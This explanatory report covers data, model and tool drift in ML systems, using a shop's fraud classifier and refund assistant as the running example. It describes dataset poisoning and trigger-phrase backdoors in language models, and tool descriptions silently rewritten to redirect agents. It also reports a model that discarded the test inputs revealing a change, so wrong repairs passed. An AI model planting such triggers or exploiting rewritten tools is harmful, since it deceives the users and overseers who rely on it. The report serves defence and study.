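where *e* is a bin's share of claims in the reference period, *a* is its share now, and the sum covers all bins. Suppose that 50% of claims used to come from customers with old accounts, 30% from customers with middling ones and 20% from customers with new ones. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is

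(−0.10) × ln(0.8) + 0 + 0.10 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063.

Many teams investigate only above 0.1, so this shift would raise no alarm, although the share of claims from new accounts grew by half.

A fixed alarm level also doesn't account for sample size. If nothing has changed and the reference period is large, chance alone produces an average index of about (number of bins − 1) / (number of new claims). With three bins and 700 claims a week, that average is 0.003, so 0.063 is about twenty times as high. With ten bins and 90 claims, the average is 0.1. The team can find a better alarm level by calculating the index between pairs of ordinary weeks. It should list any new category separately, because the formula divides by zero when a bin was empty in the reference period. Software usually replaces the zero with a tiny number, which then determines the result.

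To detect slow changes, a team needs to compare new data with a fixed reference from the period on which it trained the model. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services that predicts which chronically ill patients are likely to need hospital care. In March 2023 a new test kit came into use for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that doctors measure in blood. Clalit's monitoring flagged the shift in that input in mid-2023, and the values kept diverging over 18 months. Comparing each week with just the week before would have shown only small changes. For seasonal data, a team also needs figures from the same time of year. A shop, for example, needs last January's figures so that gift claims don't set off the alarm every year.

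Luckily, Clalit's model gave the enzyme little weight. The stability index doesn't measure how much a model relies on an input. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration, considered both how much each input had shifted and how strongly it affected predictions. The shop could rank its alarms the same way and look first at inputs that have shifted and carry a lot of weight.

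If a team tests 50 inputs for shifts every week, and each test independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the team will get at least one false alarm in 39% of weeks. Because false alarms are this frequent, it makes sense for a detected shift only to prompt someone to look at the data, and for a failed schema or completeness check to block training automatically.

### What stable inputs can hide

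Suppose 40% of damage claims have always come with a photo, and the classifier has learned that photographed damage is usually real. Then fraudsters start using image generators to fake photos. The share of claims with photos is still 40%, so the index for that input is zero, but a photo is now weaker evidence that the damage is real. Researchers call this change in the relation between the input and the correct answer *concept drift*. No measure computed only from inputs can detect it.

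Checking one input at a time can also miss a change in how inputs combine. If half of all claims come from new customers and half concern expensive goods, both indexes can stay at zero while new customers' claims shift from cheap goods to expensive ones and existing customers' claims shift the other way.

To find such changes, the shop needs correct answers for some recent claims. Clerks can investigate a random sample each week, which should include claims the classifier would refuse. Otherwise the shop rarely learns whether the people it refused were honest. If it records every refusal as a fraud, it trains the next classifier on the previous one's guesses, a problem that *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* calls a degenerate feedback loop.

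### When a hospital's records or machines change

Medicine has the best-measured examples of upstream changes. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive-care record system. The code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045, and other measurements also got new codes. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues trained models on the hospital's older records and tested them on records from later years. They measured AUROC, which for predicting deaths is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor (0.5 is no better than chance). For one type of model, a random forest, this AUROC fell by as much as 0.29, even though the researchers retrained the model every year on all earlier records. The AUROC for predicting long stays fell by 0.10.

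When experts grouped the codes by meaning, so that both heart-rate codes fed the same input, the falls shrank to 0.06 and 0.03. No doctor was using these research models, but the same remedy would suit the shop. The shop can convert every carrier's status codes into a few of its own, such as "handed to a person" and "left outside", and stop the job when an unknown code arrives. Someone has to maintain the conversion table and test it on live data. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports that input distributions in a working hospital system still differed from the historical ones after careful mapping.

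Format changes can also affect privacy. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025) examined software that removes names and other identifying details from medical notes before researchers see them. The software had become less accurate because updates to note templates and processing had changed how some of those details appeared.

In a test on stored breast-screening images taken in Grampian, Scotland, between 2016 and 2019, a software upgrade on the X-ray machines caused a commercial AI to flag far more women for recall. The AI scored each woman's images, and a score above a threshold meant that she should come back for more tests. On images from before the upgrade, it would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women in a typical month. Afterwards the monthly figure was between 24% and 39%, although the AI and its threshold were the same. The human readers' recall rate hardly changed. The AI's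 supplier eventually set a separate threshold for each version of the X-ray machines' software.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with Google's mammography AI, which recalled 6.3% of women on an older model of machine and 10.9% on a newer one. The researchers also ran the AI at 12 sites in London without letting it influence anyone's care. The first threshold, based on images from 2016, gave recall rates of 11.3% and 12.3% at the two screening services. After about two weeks the researchers chose a stricter threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The AI still ranked women by risk as well as it had on the older images, so resetting the threshold fixed much of the problem without retraining.

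A new threshold isn't always enough. In Switzerland, an AI using a single threshold flagged 23.5% of mammograms from a Siemens machine and 5.0% of those from a Philips one (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*). With a separate threshold for each machine, the AI still caught only 77% of the cancers on the Philips machine, compared with 94% for the usual two radiologists. That comparison includes only 35 cancers, but it suggests that a clinic that replaces its machine may have to stop using the AI until someone has tested it again.

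Kelly and colleagues couldn't wait for later cancers to show whether the AI had been right, so they used the recall rate as a stand-in. The shop can use the share of claims that score above its cut-off of 0.8 in the same way. If that share doubles the morning after a data change, the team should investigate without waiting for labels, before honest customers are refused.

### Failures that have little to do with learning

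When an input appears to shift, the shop's own software is a good place to look first. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviews almost 15 years of outages in one of Google's largest machine learning pipelines, the chain of programs that prepares data and trains models. Most were not mainly about machine learning. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* puts the number at 60 of 96, with causes such as scheduler mistakes or an incorrect join between data from several sources. *Demystifying ML in Production*, a set of slides by a Google engineer (McGlohon, 2021), classifies 30% of the failures as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. These figures don't quite match the 60 of 96, perhaps because some failures fitted neither category. The review covers only one company's pipeline and leaves out failures nobody noticed. Losses of accuracy are easy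 to overlook, so the true share of machine learning problems may be higher.

An ordinary database change led to an outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. The company uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A database query regenerates the file that lists the model's inputs, or *features*, every five minutes. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC, which let the query see a second set of tables, and it began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the new file over the software's limit of 200.

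Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software, and the bad file affected them differently. The newer version failed, so visitors saw error pages. The older version kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites set to block bots also blocked real people.

The cause was hard to find because engineers were updating the database one part at a time. The query produced a good file or a bad one depending on where it ran, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The team first suspected an attack. Errors had started by 11:28 (the report also gives 11:20), and at 14:30 the company restored most traffic by distributing an older copy of the file. Everything was working again by 17:06.

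A check for duplicate names or a sudden jump in the number of rows could have stopped the file before it left the database. Cloudflare has since said it will check files it generates as strictly as files from users. The data team should apply the same rule to its own training file, which is just as easy to trust because a colleague's program wrote it. If a check fails, the shop can keep using last week's classifier. An old copy of the policy is less reliable because a rule may have changed that day. Clerks should therefore handle the requests that the new rule affects.

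### Comparing a trial model with the current one

If the data passes, the team trains a trial classifier and runs both it and the current classifier on the same claims, counting fixes and negative flips as it would for a new hosted model. The test claims should be more recent than anything either classifier trained on, because the usual shortcut of mixing years can overstate how well a classifier will do on new data. Nestor and colleagues' random forest for predicting deaths scored 0.82 when they shuffled all the years together before dividing the records into training and test sets, but averaged 0.76 when they tested it only on later years.

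The test data can contain the same fault as the training data. Suppose a broken feed marks every claim from one warehouse as honest. A classifier that has learned to approve all of them will get a perfect score for that warehouse. The team can guard against this by testing the classifier on older claims that clerks checked by hand and that did not come through the new feed. Old cases go out of date, so *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which covers AI graders in hospitals, recommends pairing them with expert review of new ones.

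The team also has to reset the 0.8 cut-off to suit the new classifier's scores.

### New policy documents and the search index

No model is trained on the policy documents, so the shop tests them with questions instead. Before a new copy goes live, a program has the assistant use it to answer some fixed questions, such as how many days a customer has to return a kettle, and compares the answers with yesterday's. Someone in the legal department approves any answer that has changed. If a rule changed yesterday but no answer did, an old page is probably still in the folder. Giving each page a start date, an end date and an owner makes old pages easier to find.

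The assistant finds relevant passages with an *embedding model*, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The shop keeps an index of vectors, one for each policy passage. When a customer writes in, the same model turns the message into a vector, and the search returns the passages whose vectors are closest in direction to the message's vector.

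This works only if one model produced all the vectors. Suppose a new model gives every text its old vector rotated by 90 degrees. It is as good as the old model, because rotating all the vectors together leaves the angles between them unchanged. But if the shop uses it for customers' messages and keeps the old index, the passage that best matches a message will be at right angles to it, and the search will treat the two as unrelated. The search will usually fail with an error if the new vectors contain a different number of values, but if the number is the same, it will return the wrong passages without warning.

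Changing the embedding model therefore means rebuilding the whole index. Converting only new documents would leave the index with vectors from two models, which can't be meaningfully compared. The safe procedure is to build a second index alongside the first, run the test questions on it, and then switch to the new index and the new model for reading customers' messages in one step. The shop keeps the old index and model in case it has to go back. Rebuilding takes minutes for a few hundred policy pages, but a company with hundreds of millions of documents faces a large bill and will want to do it rarely. When a supplier retires an embedding model, the customer must rebuild by the retirement date, because after that it will still have the old index but no way to turn new questions into vectors that match it.

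### Web data that changes after someone chose it

Many large training sets are lists of web addresses, and the pages or images at those addresses may change before someone using the list downloads them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could exploit this by buying expired domains that still appear on such lists. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections. They planted nothing in the public data and found no sign that anyone else had. In a private experiment with a copy of the smaller collection, replacing 1,000 of some 400 million images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

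Their second attack needs only brief access. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a known schedule, so someone can vandalise an article just before the copying program reaches it. Editors soon repair the live article, but the error stays in the copy. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles this way, without accounting for defences such as blocking the attacker's address. The shop's nightly job has the same weakness. If it copies the policy at 02:00, anyone with a stolen staff password could raise the automatic refund limit at 01:55 and restore it at 02:05, and the assistant would use the higher limit all day. Copying only versions that a second person has approved prevents this.

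Later work makes small amounts of planted text look more dangerous. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make language models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The number needed was about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had trained on far more text. A huge training set can therefore be vulnerable even if only a tiny percentage of it is bad. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and subtler behaviour might take more documents.

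Carlini and colleagues recommend guarding against swapped content by publishing a checksum for each item, as software distributors do for packages. The downloader then discards anything that has changed. This loses a lot of data, because websites often resize or recompress their images. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their checksums. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, probably almost all of them harmless. Looser checksums that tolerate small changes would keep more, but attackers can design images that still match. Keeping a copy of the original data, where copyright and privacy law allow it, avoids both the lost images and the weaker check.

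### How often to retrain

Frequent retraining makes most sense when an opponent adapts. Cloudflare refreshes its feature file every few minutes because bot operators keep changing their tactics. Refund fraudsters adapt too, but the shop learns about a new trick only when someone discovers the first cases. Retraining daily instead of weekly wouldn't make the labels for those cases arrive sooner.

New data may also add very little. After Nestor and colleagues grouped the hospital's codes, performance stayed roughly level while the amount of training data grew tenfold. Without the grouping, yearly retraining did not prevent the collapse in 2008, and most of the models were slow to recover. Repairing the inputs helped in that study, and a new threshold helped in Kelly and colleagues' trial. Kelly and colleagues expect retraining to be necessary after large changes in how machines produce images,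 and they regard the best update frequency as an open question. All of this evidence comes from hospitals, where nobody is trying to get around the model, so a fraud classifier probably needs new data more often than these studies suggest.

Each new version also introduces some negative flips, and its benefit is hard to measure from week to week. If 2% of the shop's 700 weekly claims are fraudulent, each week adds 14 cases of fraud, far too few to show whether the new classifier is better at catching it.

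The data team can train a new version every week, which costs little and reveals faults in the data early, and put one into use only when it does better than the current version on several weeks of settled claims. That might happen every month or two. When clerks confirm a new kind of fraud in the meantime, a temporary rule in the harness can send them similar claims the same day.

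## Keeping tool calls correct when web services change

The payment tool and the carrier's website run on other companies' computers, so the shop has no file to inspect before using them, as the data team does with training data. The shop may first discover a change while processing a customer's refund.

### How a model calls a tool

A language model can't send money or open a web page by itself. It outputs text that names a tool and supplies some values, and the harness turns that text into a real request. Before that, the harness asks the payment company's MCP server for a list of its tools and gives the list to the model along with the customer's message. Under the specification of the Model Context Protocol, each tool has a name, an optional description in ordinary language, and an *input schema*, which lists the parameters the tool accepts, their types and which of them are required.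 The shop's refund tool might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | refund_payment |
| Description | Refunds a card payment. If you give no amount, it refunds the balance that remains. |
| Parameters | order_id (text, required), amount (number, optional) |

To refund the cracked kettle, the model outputs a call to refund_payment with the order number and an amount of 60. If a value is wrong, such as a date in the wrong format, the server can return an error explaining the problem, and the model can correct the value and try again.

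The model can rely only on this text and what it learned in training about similar tools. If it is unsure what "balance" means, it has to guess, whereas a programmer could phone the payment company.

### How a service can change

A service can disappear, its interface can change, or its results can change while every call still succeeds.

| Change | Payment tool | Tracking website | What the assistant receives |
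|---|---|---|---|
| The service disappears | The company shuts down interface version 3 | The carrier puts tracking behind a login | Usually an error |
| The interface changes | "order_id" becomes "order_reference" | The delivery date moves to a second tab | An error or a missing value |
| The results change | With no amount, the tool refunds the whole order instead of the remaining balance | "Delivery" shows the estimated date instead of the actual one | A believable wrong answer |

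If the payment company renames a required parameter, the server rejects calls that use the old name. A model that reads the new tool list will usually use the new name, but harness code that fills in the order number will still use the old one.

The changed results are the ones that cost money. Suppose a customer spent $60 and has already had $20 back, and the assistant calls the tool without an amount to refund the rest. The old version paid the remaining $40, but the new one pays $60, so the customer gets back $80 for a $60 order. If the customer had no earlier refund, both versions would pay $60, so a test with an ordinary order would not reveal the error. The tracking page can cause a similar error at the customer's expense. If a parcel was due on 3 November but arrived on the 8th, the assistant will count the returns period from the 3rd and refuse a customer who is still within it.

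### How often tools break or change

For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked 1,869 MCP servers on the hosting platform Smithery once a week for 12 weeks. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, a net loss of about 3% of the working servers each week. At that rate, if servers fail independently, a system that relies on five of them has about an 80% chance of losing at least one within the 12 weeks. A payment company presumably keeps its server running more reliably than the average publisher on an open platform.

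The most common failures were "bad request" (18.9%) and "internal server error" (16.7%), both of which the researchers attribute to incompatible updates. A "bad request" can also mean that the checking program used an outdated format, so some of these servers may still have worked for customers using the current one.

The researchers also examined 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The servers also tended to gain tools and parameters, and their descriptions grew longer. Reworded descriptions and new tools were the most common changes in published packages. Operators of hosted servers more often changed individual parameters, perhaps because they didn't want to disrupt connected customers.

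### What simulated updates did to agents

Old versions of real servers often no longer run, so the researchers simulated updates to 123 servers. In each round, Claude Opus 4.5 chose one of 11 kinds of change and edited the server's code, with instructions to keep existing functions working. Another model tested the result. Agents then attempted 201 tasks on the original servers and on the versions produced after three and five rounds. A typical task gave the agent 26 tools and needed about four calls. An AI grader scored how well the agent had completed each task, from 1 to 10.

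| Model | Original tools | After five updates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points on average, followed by adding one and rewording related descriptions to match (0.90) and rewording a tool's description alone (0.81). Removing a tool lowered scores by only 0.13 points, and removing parameters made almost no difference. These figures are approximate because when several updates affected the same task, the researchers divided the loss equally among them.

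The agents made about 35% more planning errors and misread results about 35% more often, but they didn't write malformed calls or choose the wrong tool much more often. In one example, an agent had to list the morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepted city names and returned trains from every station. An update then added a note to the description that another tool could look up station codes. After the update, the agent looked up codes first, searched only one station in each city and missed the other trains. Its score fell from 10 to 5, even though every call worked.

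Because an AI wrote the updates, real ones may not do as much harm. Liu and colleagues compared code changes numerically and found that the simulated updates resembled real ones about as closely as successive real updates resembled each other. This shows that the edits look realistic, but it doesn't show that real developers make each kind as often, or that they make five in a row that affect the same task.

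A second experiment used real versions of 50 servers. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on older ones. The agents did better on the newer tools, although the researchers present this as confirmation that updates cause trouble. Real updates may have improved the tools. The tasks also probably suited the version the researchers wrote them for, which put the agents at a disadvantage on any other version, newer or older. The shop is in a similar position, because its engineers wrote the assistant's instructions around the old payment tool. A customer starting today with the new tool might have no problem.

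The AI graders seem adequate for this purpose. When human experts ranked an agent's attempts on the three versions of a task, the graders' rankings correlated with theirs at 0.73 to 0.85. But the experts only ranked the attempts, so nobody has checked whether a 13.7% drop in score means the work was 13.7% worse.

Opus 4.6's score fell much less than those of the other two leading models, and the drop was less than two standard errors, so run-to-run variation could explain a good part of it. All these models are several releases behind those on sale in December 2026, and newer ones may adapt better. But a high score on unchanged tools is a poor guide to how well a model adapts, since Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 started slightly higher than Opus and lost more. Adding components around the model helped. A memory of earlier workflows recovered about half of GPT-5.4's loss, though the memory can go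 out of date.

### Checking and repairing a call

A harness can check each call before sending it. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested software that does this and asks the model to repair faulty calls. They kept the tools' function intact but added outdated examples to descriptions, renamed parameters, and added tools with similar descriptions that were wrong for the task.

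The repair layer works in four steps:

1. The model writes a call as usual.
2. A *validator*, an ordinary program, checks that the tool exists, that every required parameter is present and that the values have the right structure. If the call passes, the harness sends it.
3. If the call names no tool, the model gets the list of available tools and chooses again.
4. The model receives the customer's request, its faulty call, a short summary of the tool and the validator's list of errors. It gets one attempt to write a corrected call.

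The researchers tried this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 300 conversations from the DICE test and 200 requests from the BFCL test.

| Method, with changed tools | DICE | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| Same prompt again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Told that the call was invalid and given the tool names | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| Validate and repair | 81.3% | 80.5% |

(The two retry figures come from separate runs, in which accuracy without repair was 71.3% and 59.0%.) A second attempt alone barely helped, so the useful part must be the specific error message, such as "Missing required parameter: order_reference", which gives the model something to fix. Repair didn't break any call that the model had got right before the tools changed. Some of the gains came from fixing mistakes unrelated to the changes (10 of 29 on DICE and 12 of 45 on BFCL).

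Repairs increased token use by 32.6% on DICE and 47.1% on BFCL. The layer uses these extra tokens only on calls that fail the check, which were 16% of calls on DICE and 32% on BFCL. In a separate BFCL run, repairs would have added about 3.5 seconds per request on average. That delay is modest for a refund but would annoy someone using a voice assistant.

How much the method helps depends on the model. It raised a larger Qwen model's accuracy on BFCL from 63.5% to 84.5%, but Llama 4 Scout only reached 66.5% from the same starting point because it often failed to name a tool even when asked again. GPT-4o mini had less to repair, since the changes lowered its accuracy only from 86.5% to 84.0%. Repair brought it back to 86.0%, a gain that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit may therefore go to companies that use small models to save money.

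Look-alike tools hurt performance most in this study too. On DICE, adding one lowered performance by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for outdated examples and 0.7 for renamed parameters. The comparison is a little unfair because each conversation originally came with a single tool, so the model couldn't choose the wrong one until a look-alike was added.

MCPEvol-Bench found that reworded descriptions did nearly as much harm as new tools, while in the tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues they did very little. The tasks probably explain the difference. Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked for one call at a time, and an outdated example rarely misleads a model that has only one tool to choose. In MCPEvol-Bench, the agent had to plan several calls across dozens of tools, and it used the descriptions to decide their order. The refund assistant makes several calls per refund, so its engineers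 should take reworded descriptions seriously.

The researchers designed these changes themselves, but compared them with 11 real changes announced by Notion, which makes workplace software, and Stripe, a payment company. Six matched the simulated renames or description changes, three resembled the added tools, and two were larger redesigns that the study didn't cover.

### Repairs that run but give wrong results

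When a web service changes its results, someone has to update the code that uses it, and increasingly an AI coding agent does this work. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how often a faulty update would pass a test. They used 73 tasks based on 60 documented changes in the programming language Python, in Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and in the database SQLite. None involved a web service, but in both cases a program that worked with the old version has to give the right results with the new one.

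Some of the changes alter results without making any call fail. For example, Python's function for adding up a list of numbers became more accurate, so its totals no longer matched the slightly inaccurate ones a business had stored in its ledger.

For each task, the researchers built and ran every possible repair from a fixed set of code fragments. They used hidden tests to identify the wrong repairs, then measured how many of these a simpler check would approve. A check with typical inputs approved 41.0% of them. Adding one *edge input*, a test case written from the release note to target what had changed, cut this to 6.5%. The check rejected about 1% of correct repairs with or without the edge input.

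The 41% depends on which wrong repairs were available. When the researchers added many more fragments, tests on typical inputs missed only 27.8% of wrong repairs, because most of the new ones failed in obvious ways. They then added wrong fragments that matched the old program's results on typical inputs. Testing on the edge input still missed 16.8% of the wrong programs built from these, averaged over tasks.

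In a further experiment, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments. Each model made 208 attempts.

| Model | Wrong programs that ran without errors | Approved on typical inputs | Approved with the edge input |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, wrote the fewest wrong programs, but the edge input missed almost half of them. Twenty-three programs are too few for a precise estimate, and the fall from 71.3% to 48.1% could be chance. The pattern is plausible, though, because a better model is more likely to handle the change that the release note describes, so its remaining mistakes tend to be in places that one test doesn't cover. Of all GPT-5.6-luna's attempts, 5.8% ended in the approval of a wrong program, compared with 2.9% for gpt-oss-20b,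 so its programs were riskier to rely on after passing the test.

### Why a format check can do so well and so badly

The validator in the interface-drift study caught 65 of the 67 calls that the model got right before the changes and wrong afterwards, because those 65 broke a rule it could check. But in an earlier study of 33 tasks by Chen and colleagues, about 80% of wrong repairs passed a check that the repaired program ran and returned data in the right format.

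The two results are consistent because the studies changed different things. Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept every tool's function the same, so when a model made an error, it usually left out a parameter or named no tool. Chen and colleagues changed what the software did. A refund of $60 is as valid in format as a refund of $40, so a format check can't detect that the customer was owed $40.

Even in the interface-drift study, the validator missed many mistakes that had other causes. Of all the wrong calls on the changed tools, including those the model would have got wrong anyway, about a fifth passed the check. The shop should therefore validate every live call, which adds little overhead and catches broken requests before they reach a customer, and separately test what the payment tool does.

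### Testing a new version of the payment tool

A *contract test* checks that a service does one thing a customer relies on. The shop writes these tests itself, because the payment company doesn't know which details matter to the refund assistant. Most payment companies offer a test environment where the engineer can run the tests without moving real money.

| Test | Result the shop needs |
|---|---|
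| Refund $60 on a $60 order | The customer receives $60 |
| Give no amount after an earlier refund of $20 on a $60 order | The customer receives $40 |
| Send the same refund twice with the same reference | The customer receives one payment |
| Refund $70 on a $60 order | An error, and no payment |

After each call, the test looks up the order's balance instead of relying on the word "success" in the tool's reply.

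When the payment company announces version 4, the engineer reads the release notes and writes at least one edge input for every change that could affect refunds. If the limit for automatic refunds drops from $500 to $250, the engineer tests $249.99, $250.00 and $250.01, as well as $400, which only the old version would refund automatically. In Chen and colleagues' study, several of the wrong programs that the edge input missed had a limit or constant that was slightly off, and testing values on both sides of the boundary would catch those.

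An AI model can suggest more test inputs. Three inputs from GPT-5.6-luna, which saw the release note but not the program, worked about as well as the researchers' single input and let through 7.0% of wrong repairs from the original set of fragments. Using both sources caught more wrong programs than using either alone. Of 297 wrong programs that imitated the old results, 31 passed the researchers' input and 24 passed the model's, but only 10 passed both. Smaller models were less useful for writing tests, partly because they often produced no valid input.

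The expected results should come from running the old version rather than from a model's predictions. When models predicted the results for their own test inputs, checking against those predictions wrongly rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's. The engineer therefore sends the same requests to versions 3 and 4 in the test environment and compares the payments. As with a hosted model, the engineer saves the old version's answers before that version shuts down.

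Some differences will be intentional. If version 4 sends refunds for expired cards to the customer's bank account, the old result is no longer correct. Someone who knows the refund policy should decide each case. Chen and colleagues tried letting the model that wrote the inputs decide instead, dropping any input if the model judged that its old result no longer applied. The model discarded many of the inputs that revealed the change, and the share of wrong repairs that passed rose from 7.0% to 15.7%.

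### Approving changes to a tool's description

A payment company can reword a tool's description on its server without releasing a new version, and the model will read the new wording when it next handles a refund. The change may be an honest improvement or an attack, like those that arrive through compromised packages. DZone describes a warning, published by Microsoft's security team on 30 June 2026, about tools whose descriptions change after a company has reviewed and approved them. The new text can redirect the agent as effectively as a change to the agent's own instructions would. Each call still looks normal, so the change triggers no alarm.

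The harness can guard against this by storing a *fingerprint*, a checksum of the tool's description and schema, when someone approves the tool. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* also compares each tool with a stored baseline, and can hold sensitive calls until someone approves them. If the fingerprint of refund_payment changes, the shop can send refunds to clerks until an engineer has read the new description and rerun the contract tests.

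Most such alarms will be harmless. According to trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, they mainly come from ordinary package updates in which a maintainer has reworded a few descriptions. The guide recommends queuing a change for re-approval if it comes with a new version number, and raising a security alert if it doesn't. An attacker can raise a version number too, so the approver still has to read the text, which takes about a minute when the old and new descriptions are shown side by side.

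The harness should also hide new tools from the model until someone has approved them. If the payment company adds "refund_order" next to "refund_payment", the assistant will still see only the tool that the shop has tested. This takes little effort and protects against the change that did the most damage in both tool studies.

A fingerprint covers only the description and schema, so it stays the same if the payment company changes how the tool calculates the remaining balance but not the text. A proposal to make MCP servers publish a checksum for every tool was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *Preemptive Implementation of SEP-1766 (Digest Pinning) and SEP-1763 (Interceptor Framework)* (2026). The checksums would make changed tools easier to spot, but if they cover only a tool's definition, a server can change its results and keep the same checksum.

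### The July 2026 revision of MCP

The protocol that connects the assistant to its tools can also change. On 28 July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol released a revision described on the protocol's blog as its largest since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Previously, the harness opened a session with a server and made its calls within that session. Now each request is independent and includes the protocol version it uses. If the server doesn't support that version, it returns an error, which makes the mismatch easy to notice.

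Other changes in the revision are easier to miss. The error code for a missing document changed from −32002 to −32602, so a harness that checks for the old code will no longer recognise the error. For payments, the change in how broken connections are handled matters more. The harness can no longer resume an interrupted response and has to send the request again with a new request number (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). If the first request had already refunded the customer, the second could refund them again. To prevent this, the shop needs to give each refund its own reference, which stays the same when the harness repeats the call, and use a payment tool that pays only once per reference. The third contract test above checks this.

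Servers must now also state how long the harness may treat a tool list as fresh. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) calls this a hint, not a guarantee, because a server can change its tools before the time is up. Suppose the payment company allows five minutes and renames a parameter after two. The next call fails, and the harness can fetch the list again. If the company changes only the description, no call fails, and the model keeps using the old text for the other three minutes. The official Python software avoids this by marking lists as immediately out of date by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, but a harness may ignore the hint. For a tool that pays out money, fetching the list before every refund adds little overhead.

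The maintainers also adopted a policy for withdrawing features of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They must give at least twelve months' notice and either document how to move to a replacement or state that users need to do nothing. A practitioner writing for the Agentic AI Foundation calls the lack of such a process the most common problem in MCP systems that have been in use for a while. The payment company doesn't have to follow the policy for its own tools, but the shop can ask for a notice period in its contract.

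### Agents that operate web pages

The carrier's website gives the assistant no tool list, schema or version number. The carrier designs its pages for people, who will look around for a delivery date that has moved. None of the three studies above changed a web page, so their figures don't measure how often an agent would find the moved date.

An agent may read a web page's text, as the refund assistant does to track a parcel. It may also receive a screenshot or a list of the page's buttons and fields, and output clicks and typing. The assistant could book a collection for the cracked kettle on the carrier's site this way.

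A traditional script that clicks the second button on a parcel carrier's page breaks when the carrier adds another button above it. A script that looks for the label "Book collection" survives the new layout but fails if the label becomes "Arrange pickup". A model that reads the page each time can cope with both changes. That flexibility can also lead it to press a similar but wrong button, such as "Return to sender", where the script looking for the label would have stopped with an error.

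Many agents save procedures that worked so they can reuse them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call such a procedure a skill and define it by four parts: a condition for when it applies, the steps themselves, a condition for when it has finished, and a standard way to call it. They include checking for drift after deployment as a stage in a skill's life. They also cite a benchmark in which skills that people had selected and checked raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered those rates by 1.3 points. An engineer should therefore review a saved procedure before an agent relies on it.

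The two conditions help protect against page changes. The tracking procedure should apply only if the page shows the parcel number the assistant asked for, and it should finish only when it has found both a status and a date with the expected label. An engineer can test it on a few parcels whose history the shop knows, including one that arrived late, one that went back to the sender and one order the carrier split into two boxes. The late parcel would reveal whether the page had started showing estimated dates, because its estimated and actual delivery dates differ.

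Booking a collection needs more care than reading a page, because clicking again may book a second van. Before the final click, the harness checks the address and parcel number on the screen. Afterwards, it opens the list of bookings and checks that the collection was booked exactly once. If the carrier offers an API for tracking and bookings, the shop should use that instead of the website, so that it can validate calls and write contract tests.

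When the tracking page fails one of these checks, the harness should record the parcel's status as "unknown" and pass the claim to a clerk. Otherwise the model may take a missing delivery date to mean that the parcel was lost.

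## Noticing changes that nobody announced

The shop can test a new model or payment tool when someone tells it a change is coming. To notice an unannounced change, it has to keep measuring the system even when it seems to be working normally.

### The argument over GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many regular users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes in both directions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

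The versions were separately dated snapshots, and OpenAI offered both at once. Comparing them showed what would happen to a customer who switched from one to the other, but could not show that a fixed version had changed.

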